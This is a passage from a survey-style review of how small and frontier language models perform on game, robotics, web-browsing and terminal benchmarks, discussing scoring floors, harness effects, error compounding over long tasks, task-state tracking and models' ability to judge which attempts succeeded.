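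The averages don't show where these differences arose. Most leading models made reasonable progress in BabyAI, Baba Is AI and Crafter, a simplified game similar to Minecraft. In NetHack, the best result was about 1.5%, from OpenAI's o1-preview, which the researchers ran only on that game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made about a third as much progress, so if the six games count equally, NetHack added only about a tenth of a percentage point to the model's average. A game that every model fails lowers all the averages and makes the models look more alike.

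Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports on its page *BALROG* that BabyAI, Baba Is AI and MiniHack give 100 points for a completed task and nothing otherwise. The other three games give partial credit. NetHack's credit depends on how deep the character gets into the dungeon and how much experience it gains, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain the models' failure there. It might explain their zeros on the hardest MiniHack tasks, where a near miss scores the same as no progress.

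BALROG's public leaderboard has been updated, but it lags behind current models. Its top model is Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, which Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* page ranks 55th of 240 models in general capability. The strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better than any on the leaderboard.

### Zeros with other causes

A model can score zero on a game for reasons other than difficulty. In BALROG, Google's Gemini 1.5 models scored zero in TextWorld, a text game about exploring a house and cooking, because Google's safety filter flagged the harmless prompts as unsafe. The zero still counted towards Gemini 1.5 Pro's average of 21%, which was well below the average of the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

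Small models often fail because they don't produce valid actions. The Orak team fine-tuned the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models on about 11,000 examples of stronger models playing the games, then tested them on new characters and stages. In Darkest Dungeon, the 1-billion model went from 0 to 93.4, about the level of the best frontier models in the standard version. In Street Fighter III, it went from 0 to 42. The researchers attribute most of the improvement to the models giving valid actions more reliably. A model of this size could evidently handle the strategy of Darkest Dungeon, so its original score of zero was weak evidence of the game's difficulty.

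The same training helped less in other games. Both fine-tuned models stayed at 0 in StarCraft II and at 20 in Baba Is You, where a higher score requires assembling a winning rule. In Slay the Spire, they rose only from 0 to 8 and 10.7. A few hundred good examples per game seem not to be enough for these games, though more or better training might be. When the researchers left the game 2048 out of the training, the models still improved at it, from 0.1 to about 3, but the best model without this training scored 25.3.

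The harness can also determine whether a gap appears. The team tested GPT-4o and the 3-billion-parameter Llama model with four versions. The plainest only had the model choose an action, while the others had it first reflect on its last action, plan the next subtask, or do both. In Minecraft, both models scored zero with the plainest version, but with reflection GPT-4o rose to 50 while Llama stayed at zero. Reflection and planning together raised GPT-4o's score in Stardew Valley from 34.5 to 81.4. Llama scored zero with every version in Pokémon Red, Minecraft, Stardew Valley, StarCraft II and Slay the Spire.

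For each game, the main results in the table use the harness that worked best for GPT-4o. A different harness might have suited the small models better in some games, since Llama's average ranking was best with reflection alone and slightly worse when planning was added, possibly because the longer prompts were harder for it to follow. In five games, however, Llama scored zero with all four harnesses, so a different choice among them would not have helped.

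### Which parts of a game are hard

*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 500 short tasks in ten Game Boy games. The model saw only the screen and pressed one button at a time, for up to 75 steps. The researchers had completed every task themselves, so each one was possible.

Models were fairly good at operating menus but consistently bad at walking up to a person or an object and interacting with it. Human players would, if anything, find the menus harder, since a child can walk up to a shopkeeper before learning what the menus do. A menu stays still and labels its options in words, while walking to the shopkeeper requires judging positions from a small grey picture, getting around obstacles and stopping on exactly the right tile, facing the right way. The best model tested, Gemini 3.6 Flash, most often failed at precise perception and alignment on the screen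 and at pressing buttons at the right time.

Gemini 3.6 Flash completed 49.3% of tasks on average. The hardest games were the two Deja Vu detective adventures, in which the player picks a command such as "open" or "examine" and then clicks on an object with a cursor. No model completed more than 22% of the tasks in either. These figures are a poor measure of frontier models, because all three closed models that Ashok and colleagues tested belong to their developers' cheaper tiers and two date from 2025. The researchers note that the best models have reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, whose puzzles show the player the whole board.

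Familiarity also makes a game easier. Frontier models could recite nearly every step needed to finish the official games Pokémon Red and Pokémon Crystal, but less than 30% of the steps for two fan-made games in the same style. The researchers then had the same system, built on Gemini 3.6 Flash, play both kinds. In Pokémon Red, it planned from the first frame to trigger a scene with Professor Oak, and within 100 rounds it had chosen its first Pokémon, won a battle and reached the next city. In Pokémon Brown, one of the fan-made games, it wandered around the first town, got stuck in a loop and never obtained a Pokémon. The two games appear to make similar demands, so rating the abilities each requires, or measuring how long a human beginner needs, would miss most of this difference.

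AI GameStore gives the best evidence on tasks that combine several abilities, although none of the seven models it tested is small. Each model played two minutes of each game, which paused once per second while the model chose its next actions. Ying and colleagues set the median human score for each game to 100. The models came closest to human scores in games that relied heavily on just one ability, and their scores fell sharply as the number of abilities increased.

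The kind of ability a game demands may matter as much as the number of abilities. In the 17 games that mainly tested visual processing, the models averaged 15.5% of the human score. In the four that mainly tested planning, they averaged 3.6%, slightly below the 4.7% for games that combined several demands equally. Four games are too few to be conclusive, and the researchers found that even 100 games were not enough for a reliable statistical model of how all seven ratings together affect scores.

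The overall results also show how an average can mislead when many scores are at the floor. GPT-5.2 had the best overall score, 8.3% of the human level, but the models' results varied widely between games. They scored below 1% of the human median on 30 to 40 of the 100 games and between 10% and 30% on most others, and they beat the median person at a handful. The overall score is a geometric mean, which multiplies the 100 scores together and takes the 100th root, with anything below 1 counted as 1. A model that scored 20 on 65 games and hit the floor on the other 35 would get 20 to the power of 0.65, or 7.0, which is close to the leading models' overall scores but far from its own score on any single game.

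### Where the rankings change

Models often finish in a different order from one game to the next, even allowing for ties and luck. The clearest reversal in Orak is between o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Ace Attorney, a courtroom game, o3-mini averaged 91.7 and Gemini 55.7, and each model's score varied by only a few points between attempts. In Pokémon Red, Gemini averaged 83.3 and o3-mini scored zero every time. That zero may reflect difficulty with the harness rather than the game, but a single ability score for each model could not explain both results.

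Adding pictures to the same games can change which model scores higher. Paglieri and colleagues ran five of BALROG's games both with text alone and with an added picture of the screen. GPT-4o's average score fell from 32.3% with text alone to 22.6% with pictures, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 21.0% to 25.8%. Part of Gemini's rise comes from leaving TextWorld out of the picture average, since that game has no pictures and Gemini had scored zero on it. The omission makes GPT-4o's fall harder to explain, and the researchers suspect that the pictures confused it.

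Other reversals rest on few trials. In GameBoyWorlds, the open model Gemma-4-31B did significantly better overall than the closed models GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. But in Bomberman Pocket, a game about trapping enemies with bombs, GPT-5-mini scored highest, with 84% to Gemma's 72%. With 50 tasks per game, that is 42 successes against 36, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.2). The *LLM-Quest Benchmark* reports that GPT-4o-mini was the only one of five models to complete both text adventures set in the universe of the game Space Rangers in the first run, in March 2025. Each model attempted each quest only once, so this is very weak evidence.

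The strangest ranking comes from direct contests between models. Orak pitted eight models against each other in Street Fighter III, with every model playing the same character and each pair meeting for three rounds. Minitron-8B, a small model, came first. In StarCraft II, it finished in the second group, alongside GPT-4o, although it had never beaten the game's built-in opponent. One model wins a direct contest even if both play badly, so these contests can reveal differences between models that all fail the ordinary task. But beating a poor player is a different skill from beating a competent one. The StarCraft II ranking is also based on only one match per pair, so a rerun could produce a quite different ranking.

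Model rankings are more consistent when scores are averaged over many games. In AI GameStore, the overall ranking of the seven models closely matched their ranking on an index of general ability built from other tests (a rank correlation of 0.94), although seven models are few and the researchers could not reliably separate the top six. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison for Earthborne Rangers, a cooperative card game, by plotting each model's score against the one predicted from its general capability index. Some models score higher than predicted and others lower.

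A more realistic formula would give each model several abilities and each task its own weight for every ability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁ × ability₁ + w₂ × ability₂ + … − difficulty)))

With this version, o3-mini can beat Gemini in a game that mostly rewards one ability and lose in a game that rewards another. But it also has many more numbers to estimate, and a benchmark with a dozen games and a few attempts at each provides too little data to estimate them precisely. For most published comparisons, the single scale is the best available summary. It works well enough for judging which of two models is better across a broad set of games, but it is much less reliable for predicting which will do better in one particular game, especially one that relies on judging distances, reading a picture or remembering a plot.

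## Task length and the compounding of errors

Even when every step of a long task is easy, each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. A task's horizon is its length, measured in steps, in stages that depend on each other, or in the time a skilled person needs to complete it. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, distinguishes a task's horizon from the amount of text a model can read at once, which is a property of the model.

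### Why small differences grow

Suppose a model performs each step correctly with probability p, mistakes on different steps are independent, and any mistake ends the attempt. The probability of completing n steps is then

P = pⁿ

The table compares a model that gets 99% of steps right with one that gets 99.9% right.

| Steps | 99% per step | 99.9% per step | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
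| 1 | 99.0% | 99.9% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% | 8.6 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% | 53.9 |
| 255 | 7.7% | 77.5% | 69.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% | 36.8 |
| 5,000 | 0% | 0.7% | 0.7 |

A one-step test hardly separates the two models. If each made 20 attempts, there would be about an 80% chance that both got a perfect score. On a 100-step task, the first model usually fails and the second usually succeeds. The gap in success rates is widest at about 255 steps and then shrinks, because the better model's rate is also falling toward zero.

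To find the longest task a model can complete with a given success rate s, set pⁿ equal to s and solve for n:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

If any error fails the task and errors are independent, a model that errs on 1% of steps has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. A model that errs on 0.1% of steps has the same chance at about 693 steps. When errors are rare, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so a model with a tenth of the errors can handle tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) concludes that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

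The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant, that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects them. None of these holds in general.

### Following a plan for many turns

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The model needs no planning or outside knowledge to carry out these steps, because the dictionary provides the numbers and each word determines which one to add.

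One study compared Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. All except the two 4-billion-parameter models were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones in both families, including when they reasoned before answering. This is good evidence that size can matter on long tasks even when it makes almost no difference to a single step.

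A model that is 99% accurate on every turn has about a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without an error. In the experiments, however, accuracy per turn fell as the runs got longer. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns that the model sees. When they replaced every earlier answer with a correct one, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so a longer record reduces accuracy even when it contains no mistakes. Accuracy was lower still when they inserted wrong answers, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers increased. The researchers call this effect of earlier mistakes self-conditioning. It happens because a language model learns to continue text in a likely way, and another mistake is a likely continuation of a record that contains many.

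Increasing model size helped with only one of these problems. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but they still made more mistakes when the record contained mistakes. Reasoning before each answer removed this effect in the Qwen3 models. They were about as accurate after a record of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one, possibly because they worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Showing the model only the most recent turns also helped, though that is safe only if those turns contain everything the model needs. In this task they do, because the last total includes everything before it.

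Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B's chance of a perfect run fell below 50% so early, because a perfect run contains no mistakes for the model to imitate. The effect matters in tasks where the model can still succeed after a mistake, which include many games and most robot tasks.

In another test, the researchers put all the words into one message and measured how long the list could get before accuracy fell below 80%. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If accuracy followed pⁿ exactly, the accuracy per word would be 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.81% for Gemini. All three models were at the frontier in 2025, yet their limits differed by a factor of up to 18, a gap that a ten-word test would probably not have shown.

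### The half-life of a model

The same formula works with time in place of steps. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a model has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task, where the minutes are those a human would need. The model then has a half-life h, like a radioactive substance, and its success rate on a task of length t is

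P = 2^(−t/h)

A model with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of less than a minute. Ord found that this pattern fitted the results on a set of research-engineering tasks collected by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities.

Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton which found that the chance of failure per minute probably falls during a task. Hamilton used a slightly more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution, which adds a number K:

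P = 2^(−(t/h)^K)

When K is 1, this is the original half-life formula. When K is below 1, the model does worse than that formula predicts on tasks shorter than h and better on longer ones. With an illustrative K of 0.6, the success rate would be 74% instead of 84% on a task a quarter as long as h, and 20% instead of 6% on a task four times as long as h.

The failure rate per step can fall during a task because tasks differ in difficulty, even if models do not become more careful as they go. Suppose a model gets 98% of steps right on half of its tasks and never makes a mistake on the other half. Its average accuracy at the start is 99%, so pⁿ predicts a success rate of 37% over 100 steps. The true rate is 57%, because all the mistakes occur in the harder half. The failure rate per step also falls from 1% at the start to about 0.2% by the hundredth step, since most of the attempts still running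 by then are on the easier tasks.

This may be why Ord found the opposite trend to Sinha and colleagues. The running-total task is equally hard at every step, so a rising error rate there reflects a change in the model's performance. METR's tasks vary greatly, and the ones a model fails early are likely the ones it finds hard. In either case, a model's average accuracy on single steps is not enough to predict its success on a long task. Ord's data come from research engineering, so they don't establish a half-life for any model in games or robot control.

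### Mistakes that a model can undo

If a model makes a mistake on a fraction e of its steps and repairs a fraction r of those mistakes, only the remaining ones are fatal:

P = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs 90% of its mistakes has the same chance of completing a task as one that makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps and repairs none. Better recovery can therefore help a model complete longer tasks as much as greater accuracy can.

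Some tasks allow more recovery from errors than others. In SnakeBench, a model that hits a wall has lost, but in the drone study, a model that wrongly declared that it had arrived lost only a little time and could try again. Correcting mistakes takes steps, however, so under a time limit, many small mistakes can still add up to a failure.

Recovery also requires the model to detect that something went wrong and try something else. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs from ALFWorld, a simulated household in which models act through text, and estimated that 48% resembled self-conditioning, with the model repeating earlier mistakes until it failed. The estimate is rough, because judging which steps were mistakes is subjective and a model may also repeat itself because it cannot generate an alternative.

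### Robot tasks that get longer

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks and measured how quickly success fell. One set of tasks used a simulated two-armed robot and three coloured cubes. The model received the cubes' positions and could use four commands: return the robot to its starting pose, move a gripper to a given position, close a gripper, and open a gripper. Longer tasks combined more subtasks, such as stacking one cube and then moving another.

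| Task length | GPT-5-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Second | 40.7% | 25.9% |
| Third | 25.9% | 11.1% |
| Longest | 7.4% | 3.7% |

The paper mostly refers to "GPT-5 variants", but its description of the experiments names GPT-5-mini, OpenAI's cheaper model. People cannot run either model on their own devices. The results therefore show that models well above the small class can fail on longer tasks, but they do not compare small models with large ones. The averages are consistent with nine tasks attempted three times each at every length, so the scores in the last row would be two successes and one success out of 27. The differences between the two models could easily be due to chance.

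The drop from the first row to the last is much too large to be chance and too steep for simple compounding to explain. If GPT-5-mini succeeded at each subtask 92.6% of the time, its success rate would fall to 40.7% only after about 12 subtasks in a row. Wang and colleagues describe robot tasks that become nearly impossible for the models after only three sequential steps.

The longer tasks must therefore have been harder in some other way. In one failed plan, the robot picked up a cube, moved to a second one, and tried to grasp it while still holding the first. That mistake can't happen in a task with a single cube. Combining subtasks creates new conditions the model must track, so its success on the separate subtasks overestimates its success on the combined task.

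The model also could not recover from errors, because it wrote the entire plan before the robot moved and received no feedback. This was therefore not a control task in the sense used here. A model given a new observation after each movement might have detected that the gripper was full.

Wang and colleagues argue that larger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems, because most failures came from poor planning, forgotten constraints and similar causes. That may be right, but their experiments don't test it because they did not compare sizes within a model family. They also found that in three other kinds of task, involving websites, operating systems and databases, the two models' scores converged once both began to fail, which is the same floor effect caused by task length instead of difficulty.

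### Counter-evidence from web browsing

If larger models make fewer mistakes per step, their advantage should grow with the length of the task. Microsoft's Fara-1.5 models operate a web browser by looking at screenshots. To build them, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026, *Fara-1.5*) fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters on the same data. They then grouped the models' attempts at web tasks by the number of actions taken. All three sizes had nearly the same success rate at most lengths, which seems at first to contradict the prediction, and the larger models did better only among the longest runs.

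But the larger models were better overall. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on real websites, the success rate was 57.3% for the smallest model and 63.4% and 72.3% for the larger two, with 95% margins of error of about 4 points. Both findings can be true because the researchers counted the actions each model took, which may be far more than the task required. A model that gets lost keeps clicking, so failure is often the reason a run is long.

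Suppose two models each succeed on 90% of short runs and 10% of long ones, so that a chart of success by run length would show identical curves. If 80% of the larger model's runs are short but only half of the smaller model's are, the larger model succeeds 74% of the time overall and the smaller one 50%.

The Fara-1.5 results fit this explanation. Failed runs often continued to the 100-action limit, and the smaller models had more of them. The three models took similar numbers of actions on tasks that all of them solved. The larger models' advantage came mostly from solving more of the hard tasks, which also took more actions.

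The result is still a reason not to assume that small models fail because they make more slips per action. When the smaller Fara models succeeded, they were about as efficient as the largest one. All three were trained on successful GPT-5.4 runs filtered for efficiency, and this shared training may have removed differences between the original models. Mistakes are also easier to recover from on web pages than in many games, because pages usually don't change until the next click and there is a back button.

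A better test would compare several sizes of one model on tasks that have a fixed minimum length and let the model correct its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues compared model sizes on tasks of controlled length, but counted any mistake as a failure. The Fara-1.5 tests allowed corrections but did not control task length.

### Number of actions and number of things to track

Two tasks with the same number of actions can make very different demands on a model. *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents* (Wang and Li, 2026) gives the example of putting a lipstick into a bag. If the lipstick is on the table, the model only has to pick it up and put it in. If it could be in any of several drawers, or someone might move it during the task, the model also has to search, remember which drawers it has checked and notice any change.

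They call this demand the task-state horizon and measure it with three numbers, all based on the shortest possible solution:

- how many steps the model has to remember a fact between learning it and last using it
- how many actions it takes to uncover a hidden fact
- how many facts change during the task because of outside events

The benchmark has 588 episodes in which a simulated robot tidies a desk, packs food or does similar chores. In the main test, the model receives a text description of the objects currently visible and chooses one action at a time, such as opening a drawer, for up to 100 steps. An episode counts as a success only if the model completes every part of the goal and then stops. The shortest solutions average about 22 actions. The table shows eight of the 15 models, and its last two columns cover the tabletop tasks.

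| Model | Tabletop success | Indoor success | Actions that were possible | Repeated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.4% | 82.5% | 97.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.6% | 80.4% | 89.2% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.1% | 41.8% | 93.6% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 9.3% | 9.0% | 81.6% | 51.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 2.3% | 0.5% | 31.3% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.5% | 0.5% | 69.7% | 46.7% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 0% | 0% | 38.1% | 68.7% |
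| Cosmos-Reason1-7B | 0% | 0% | 22.6% | 63.6% |

The small models scored near zero, but size explains only part of this. Qwen3-VL improved from 1.5% to 9.3% on the tabletop tasks when its size increased from 8 to 32 billion parameters, and InternVL3.5 improved from 2.3% to 6.3% between 8 and 38 billion. These gains are small compared with the remaining gap to GPT-5.5, whose size is unknown. RoboBrain2.0, a model family built for robotics, scored only 0.3% at 32 billion parameters.

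Most of the actions the two 7-billion-parameter models chose were impossible at that moment, such as opening a drawer that was already open. They would probably have struggled with much shorter chores too, so their scores of zero are weak evidence of how well they handle long ones.

GPT-5.4 is a better example of losing track. Nearly 94% of its actions were possible, close to GPT-5.5's 97%, but almost half repeated something it had already tried. Opening the same drawer again is possible but gets the model no closer to the goal. The p in pⁿ therefore has to be the probability of a useful step, and whether a step is useful depends on what the model has already done.

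A single mistake rarely made a task fail in this benchmark. In one version of each scene, the researchers deliberately made some actions fail, which lowered the average success rate on tabletop tasks by only 1.9 percentage points, from roughly 25%. GPT-5.5 completed one cosmetics-storage task in 84 steps. The shortest solutions to such tasks take about 30, but most of the extra steps only made the run longer.

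Successes also clustered much more than they would if errors were independent. In one cosmetics scene with 20 subgoals, the 15 models completed 53% of the subgoals on average. If each subgoal had an independent 53% chance of being completed, about three attempts in a million would complete all 20, but 4.8% of attempts did. A few strong models finished nearly everything while many weak ones stalled early, so the 53% average isn't typical of either group.

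Wang and Li found that the length of the shortest solution was only moderately correlated with how hard a scene was for the models. The models succeeded 9.5% of the time on one dining-table scene that needs 19 actions, and 21% of the time on a toy-tidying scene that needs 29. Measures such as the share of repeated actions correlated more strongly with success, but these describe what the models did during the attempt, so some of that correlation is unsurprising.

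Changes to the tasks are more informative. Adding an object to the goal, which lengthens the task, lowered the average tabletop success rate by 4.3 points, while hiding an object the model needed lowered it by 10.4. The harness made hidden objects especially difficult because it showed each model only what was currently visible and a list of its last 16 actions, so the prompt no longer included a drawer's contents once they were out of sight.

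## Keeping track of the task and recognising success

A model that keeps opening the same empty drawer may have misread what was inside, forgotten that it already looked, or failed to think of a better place to search. The failed episode looks much the same in each case. A model can also finish a task without recognising it, like the drones that reached their target without declaring arrival. And a model that overestimates its chances of success will attempt tasks it should pass to a person or a stronger model.

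Researchers can separate these abilities by supplying one of them from outside. For example, if a model plays much better when software gives it an exact description of the screen, then part of its problem was reading the screen.

### Reading the screen and choosing a strategy

A high success rate does not prove that a model perceives its surroundings. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on ALFWorld, a text-based household game. The model solved 91.8% of new games, and still solved 74.6% when the researchers blanked out every description of the room. The prompt still revealed where some objects were because it listed the currently possible actions, and "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" appears on that list only if the bowl is there. When the researchers also added false entries to the list, the success rate fell to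 23.9%.

PlayScriptBench measures perception and strategy separately. In *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models write programs that play 16 browser games, including Snake, Tetris and Flappy Bird. One part of each program finds objects in the pixels, a second turns their positions into useful facts, such as the nearest obstacle, and a third chooses the moves. The observation score grades the first two parts. For the strategy score, the researchers gave the third part a correct reading of the screen, so a model's misreadings could not lower the score.

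The models that were best at reading the screen (observation) were not the best at strategy. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tied for the highest observation score, at 0.53 out of 1, but ranked tenth and fourth in strategy. Qwen 3.6 Plus ranked first in strategy and seventh in observation, while Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked fifth in strategy and last in observation. The rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.3, which could easily be due to chance with 13 models.

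Playing well takes both strategy and the ability to read the screen. When the programs had to use the models' own reading of the screen, Luna's strategy score fell from 0.255 to 0.013, and Qwen 3.6 Plus's from 0.600 to 0.052. However, reading the screen here means writing image-processing code, and a model that does this badly may still describe the same picture well. The strategy scores are also relative to the 13 models tested, with 0 for the worst result in each game and 1 for the best.

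PlayScriptBench has no pair of models that differ only in size, so it can't show which ability declines more when a model shrinks. *Downscaling Intelligence* (2025) comes closer, though it uses questions about images instead of games. It reports that using a smaller language model for perception hurt results about as much as using one for reasoning, and sometimes more. This held even for questions meant to test reasoning.

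### Remembering what remains to be done

*MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) has models direct one to three simulated robots through skills such as "take" and "put". Software reports what the robots detect, so the models don't have to interpret images. The difficulty is keeping track of the mission. A user may set a rule early on about where certain objects belong, or interrupt one delivery with another and expect the robot to resume the first. The missions need between 10 and 90 successful skill calls, and the full test has 1,254 episodes.

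Three open models with 4 to about 20 billion parameters rarely completed even the short missions without being trained on them. Memory was part of the reason. In episodes without faults or interruptions, gpt-oss-20b, the largest of the three, succeeded 5.7% of the time when it was given the whole history, 3.0% when given only the last 32 messages, and 1.0% when given only the last eight.

The researchers then split the job between two copies of gpt-oss-20b, one keeping notes on the state of the task and the other choosing actions from those notes. This did worse than a single copy working from the full history, because the notes left out information that the second copy could not recover. When the researchers replaced the notes with a correct list of completed and remaining goals, the model did better than the single copy. The model could therefore make better decisions when given an accurate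 record of the task, but it could not produce that record itself.

Fine-tuning helped a small model much more. Bernat and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 261,646 examples in which a program worked out the correct next decision. The table shows the model's results as percentages, with and without faults and interruptions.

| Skill calls needed | Success as released | Success after fine-tuning | Goals completed after fine-tuning |
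|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 2.4 | 72.7 | 80.4 |
| 16–30 | 1.7 | 39.3 | 66.6 |
| 31–45 | 1.6 | 32.4 | 52.7 |
| 46–65 | 0 | 30.0 | 53.4 |
| 66–90 | 0 | 21.9 | 37.2 |

Four billion parameters are evidently enough for most of the short missions. The training taught the model both the required reply format and how to do the tasks, and the researchers do not claim to know which mattered more. The model succeeded in 24% of episodes in packaging, a scenario left out of the training, compared with 38% on new missions of familiar kinds. On a smaller shared set of episodes, it came close to GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini Robotics-ER 2 on short missions and fell further behind on longer ones.

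Length may not be the only reason for the decline, because the longest missions are also more likely to involve several robots (12 of 28, compared with 3 of the 13 short missions). Without faults or interruptions, the fine-tuned model succeeded in 23 of 34 single-robot missions but only 4 of 35 multi-robot ones. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 25 of the single-robot missions and 26 of the multi-robot ones. After an interruption, the fine-tuned model finished the suspended work in none of 12 cases, while GPT-6.1 Sol finished it in 12 of 21.

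Weak models also lose track more often than strong ones when they work from images. *AsgardBench* (2026), by Tupini, Liden and colleagues, tested nine models on simulated household chores. Success rates ranged from 5.8% for Llama-4 Maverick to 76.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. The weaker models were much more likely to attempt actions that were impossible because of what they were holding, such as picking up a second object. Weak and strong models tried to use objects that were out of view about equally often. None of the nine models is small, so these results apply to weaker models in general.

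### Thirty-two attempts at each task

Suvarna and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Los Angeles, made the most direct comparison of small and frontier models on these abilities. They used 100 tasks from the TBLite benchmark and 89 harder ones from Terminal-Bench 2.1. In both, the model works in a terminal, a window where it types commands to set up servers, repair programs or process data. The frontier model was GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters. The small models were Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, which is Qwen3.5-9B fine-tuned for terminal work.

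Each model attempted each task 32 times, starting from a fresh copy of the computer, and an automatic test graded the result. The researchers reported pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the estimate for that task is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. A model that succeeds in 4 of 32 attempts has a pass@1 of 12.5% and a pass@8 of about 70%. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks, and pass@32 is simply the share of tasks that the model solved at least once.

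| TBLite | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 85.0% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 84.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 92.0% |

The gap between Tmax-9B and GLM-5.2 fell from 17.7 points with one attempt to 8.0 points with 32. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Tmax-9B scored 61.8% with 32 attempts, close to GLM-5.2's 62.3% with one. Many of the small models' failures were therefore on tasks they could sometimes solve.

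Part of the narrowing is a ceiling effect. GLM-5.2's odds of success were about 2.2 times Tmax-9B's at both one attempt and 32 attempts. The gap at one attempt is also uncertain, because an appendix lists an average of 79.7% for GLM-5.2 over three trials with the same harness. With that figure, the gap would start at about 25 points and the odds ratio at 3.2, so the odds ratio would have fallen too.

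Tmax-9B's extra training gave it a 13-point lead over the other small model, Qwen3.5-9B, with one attempt, but over 32 attempts it solved 84 TBLite tasks and Qwen3.5-9B solved 85. On this benchmark, the training seems to have made the model more reliable without increasing the number of tasks it could solve. On the harder benchmark, Tmax-9B solved 55 tasks and Qwen3.5-9B solved 50.

### Picking out the attempt that worked

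A high pass@32 is useful only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. The benchmark has an automatic test for this, but a user often doesn't. Suvarna and colleagues therefore gave all three models the same 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task. Each model read the commands and their output, scored every attempt from 0 to 1, and picked the one with the highest score.

A random pick would succeed 42.0% of the time on TBLite and a perfect one 85.0%. The researchers measured how much of that possible gain each model recovered:

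gain recovered = (success of chosen attempts − pass@1) / (pass@32 − pass@1)

GLM-5.2's choices succeeded 64.6% of the time, recovering 22.6 of the possible 43 points, or 53%. Qwen3.5-9B recovered 28% and Tmax-9B 31%. A user with only Qwen3.5-9B who made 32 attempts and let the model choose would succeed 54.2% of the time, about the same as with a single attempt by Tmax-9B. In one task, Qwen rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successful when only one had worked.

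The size of this gap depends on which model made the attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GLM-5.2 recovered 65% of the possible gain from Qwen's attempts, compared with 41% and 45% for the small models. The gap was small on GLM-5.2's own attempts, where GLM-5.2 recovered 52% and Tmax-9B 47%. The models had to judge from text alone, and a model that could run its own tests might do considerably better.

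Larger models are also better at judging from video whether a robot has completed its task. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of 2,197 attempts at robot tasks had succeeded. It used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on successes and failures, so guessing scores 0.50. The Qwen3-VL models scored 0.53 with 2 billion parameters, 0.65 with 4 billion and 0.69 with 8 billion. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached only 0.77, and no model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on whether two parts are touching. When the evidence was ambiguous, models tended to call the attempt a success.

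Training can greatly improve a small model's judgement. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to find mistakes in other models' work. When Scout chose among a fixed set of attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 90.2% of tasks succeeded, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. *SWE-Critix* (2026) reports that an untrained Qwen3 model judged nearly every failed coding attempt a success, while a trained version caught 64% of the failures.

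But such training may not carry over to new settings. In FailBench, which draws on 14 sources, five specialist failure detectors could be compared with their original models, and all five did worse. Scout's lead was also larger on terminal tasks, which supplied most of its training examples, than on software repair.

### Predicting success before starting

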